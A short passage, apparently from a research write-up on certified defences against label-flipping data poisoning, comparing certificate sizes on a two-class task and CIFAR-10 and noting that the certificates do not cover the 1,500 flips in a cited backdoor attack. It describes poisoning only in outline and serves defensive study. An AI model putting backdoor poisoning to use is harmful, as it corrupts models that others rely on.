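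That two-class task also shows that certificates can be large. A specialized version of Levine and Feizi's method reached 95.5% accuracy on it and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%. On CIFAR-10, a 5% budget is 2,500 flips, far more than any of the CIFAR-10 certificates cover. Those certificates also don't cover the 1,500 flips in Dey and Islam's backdoor attack.
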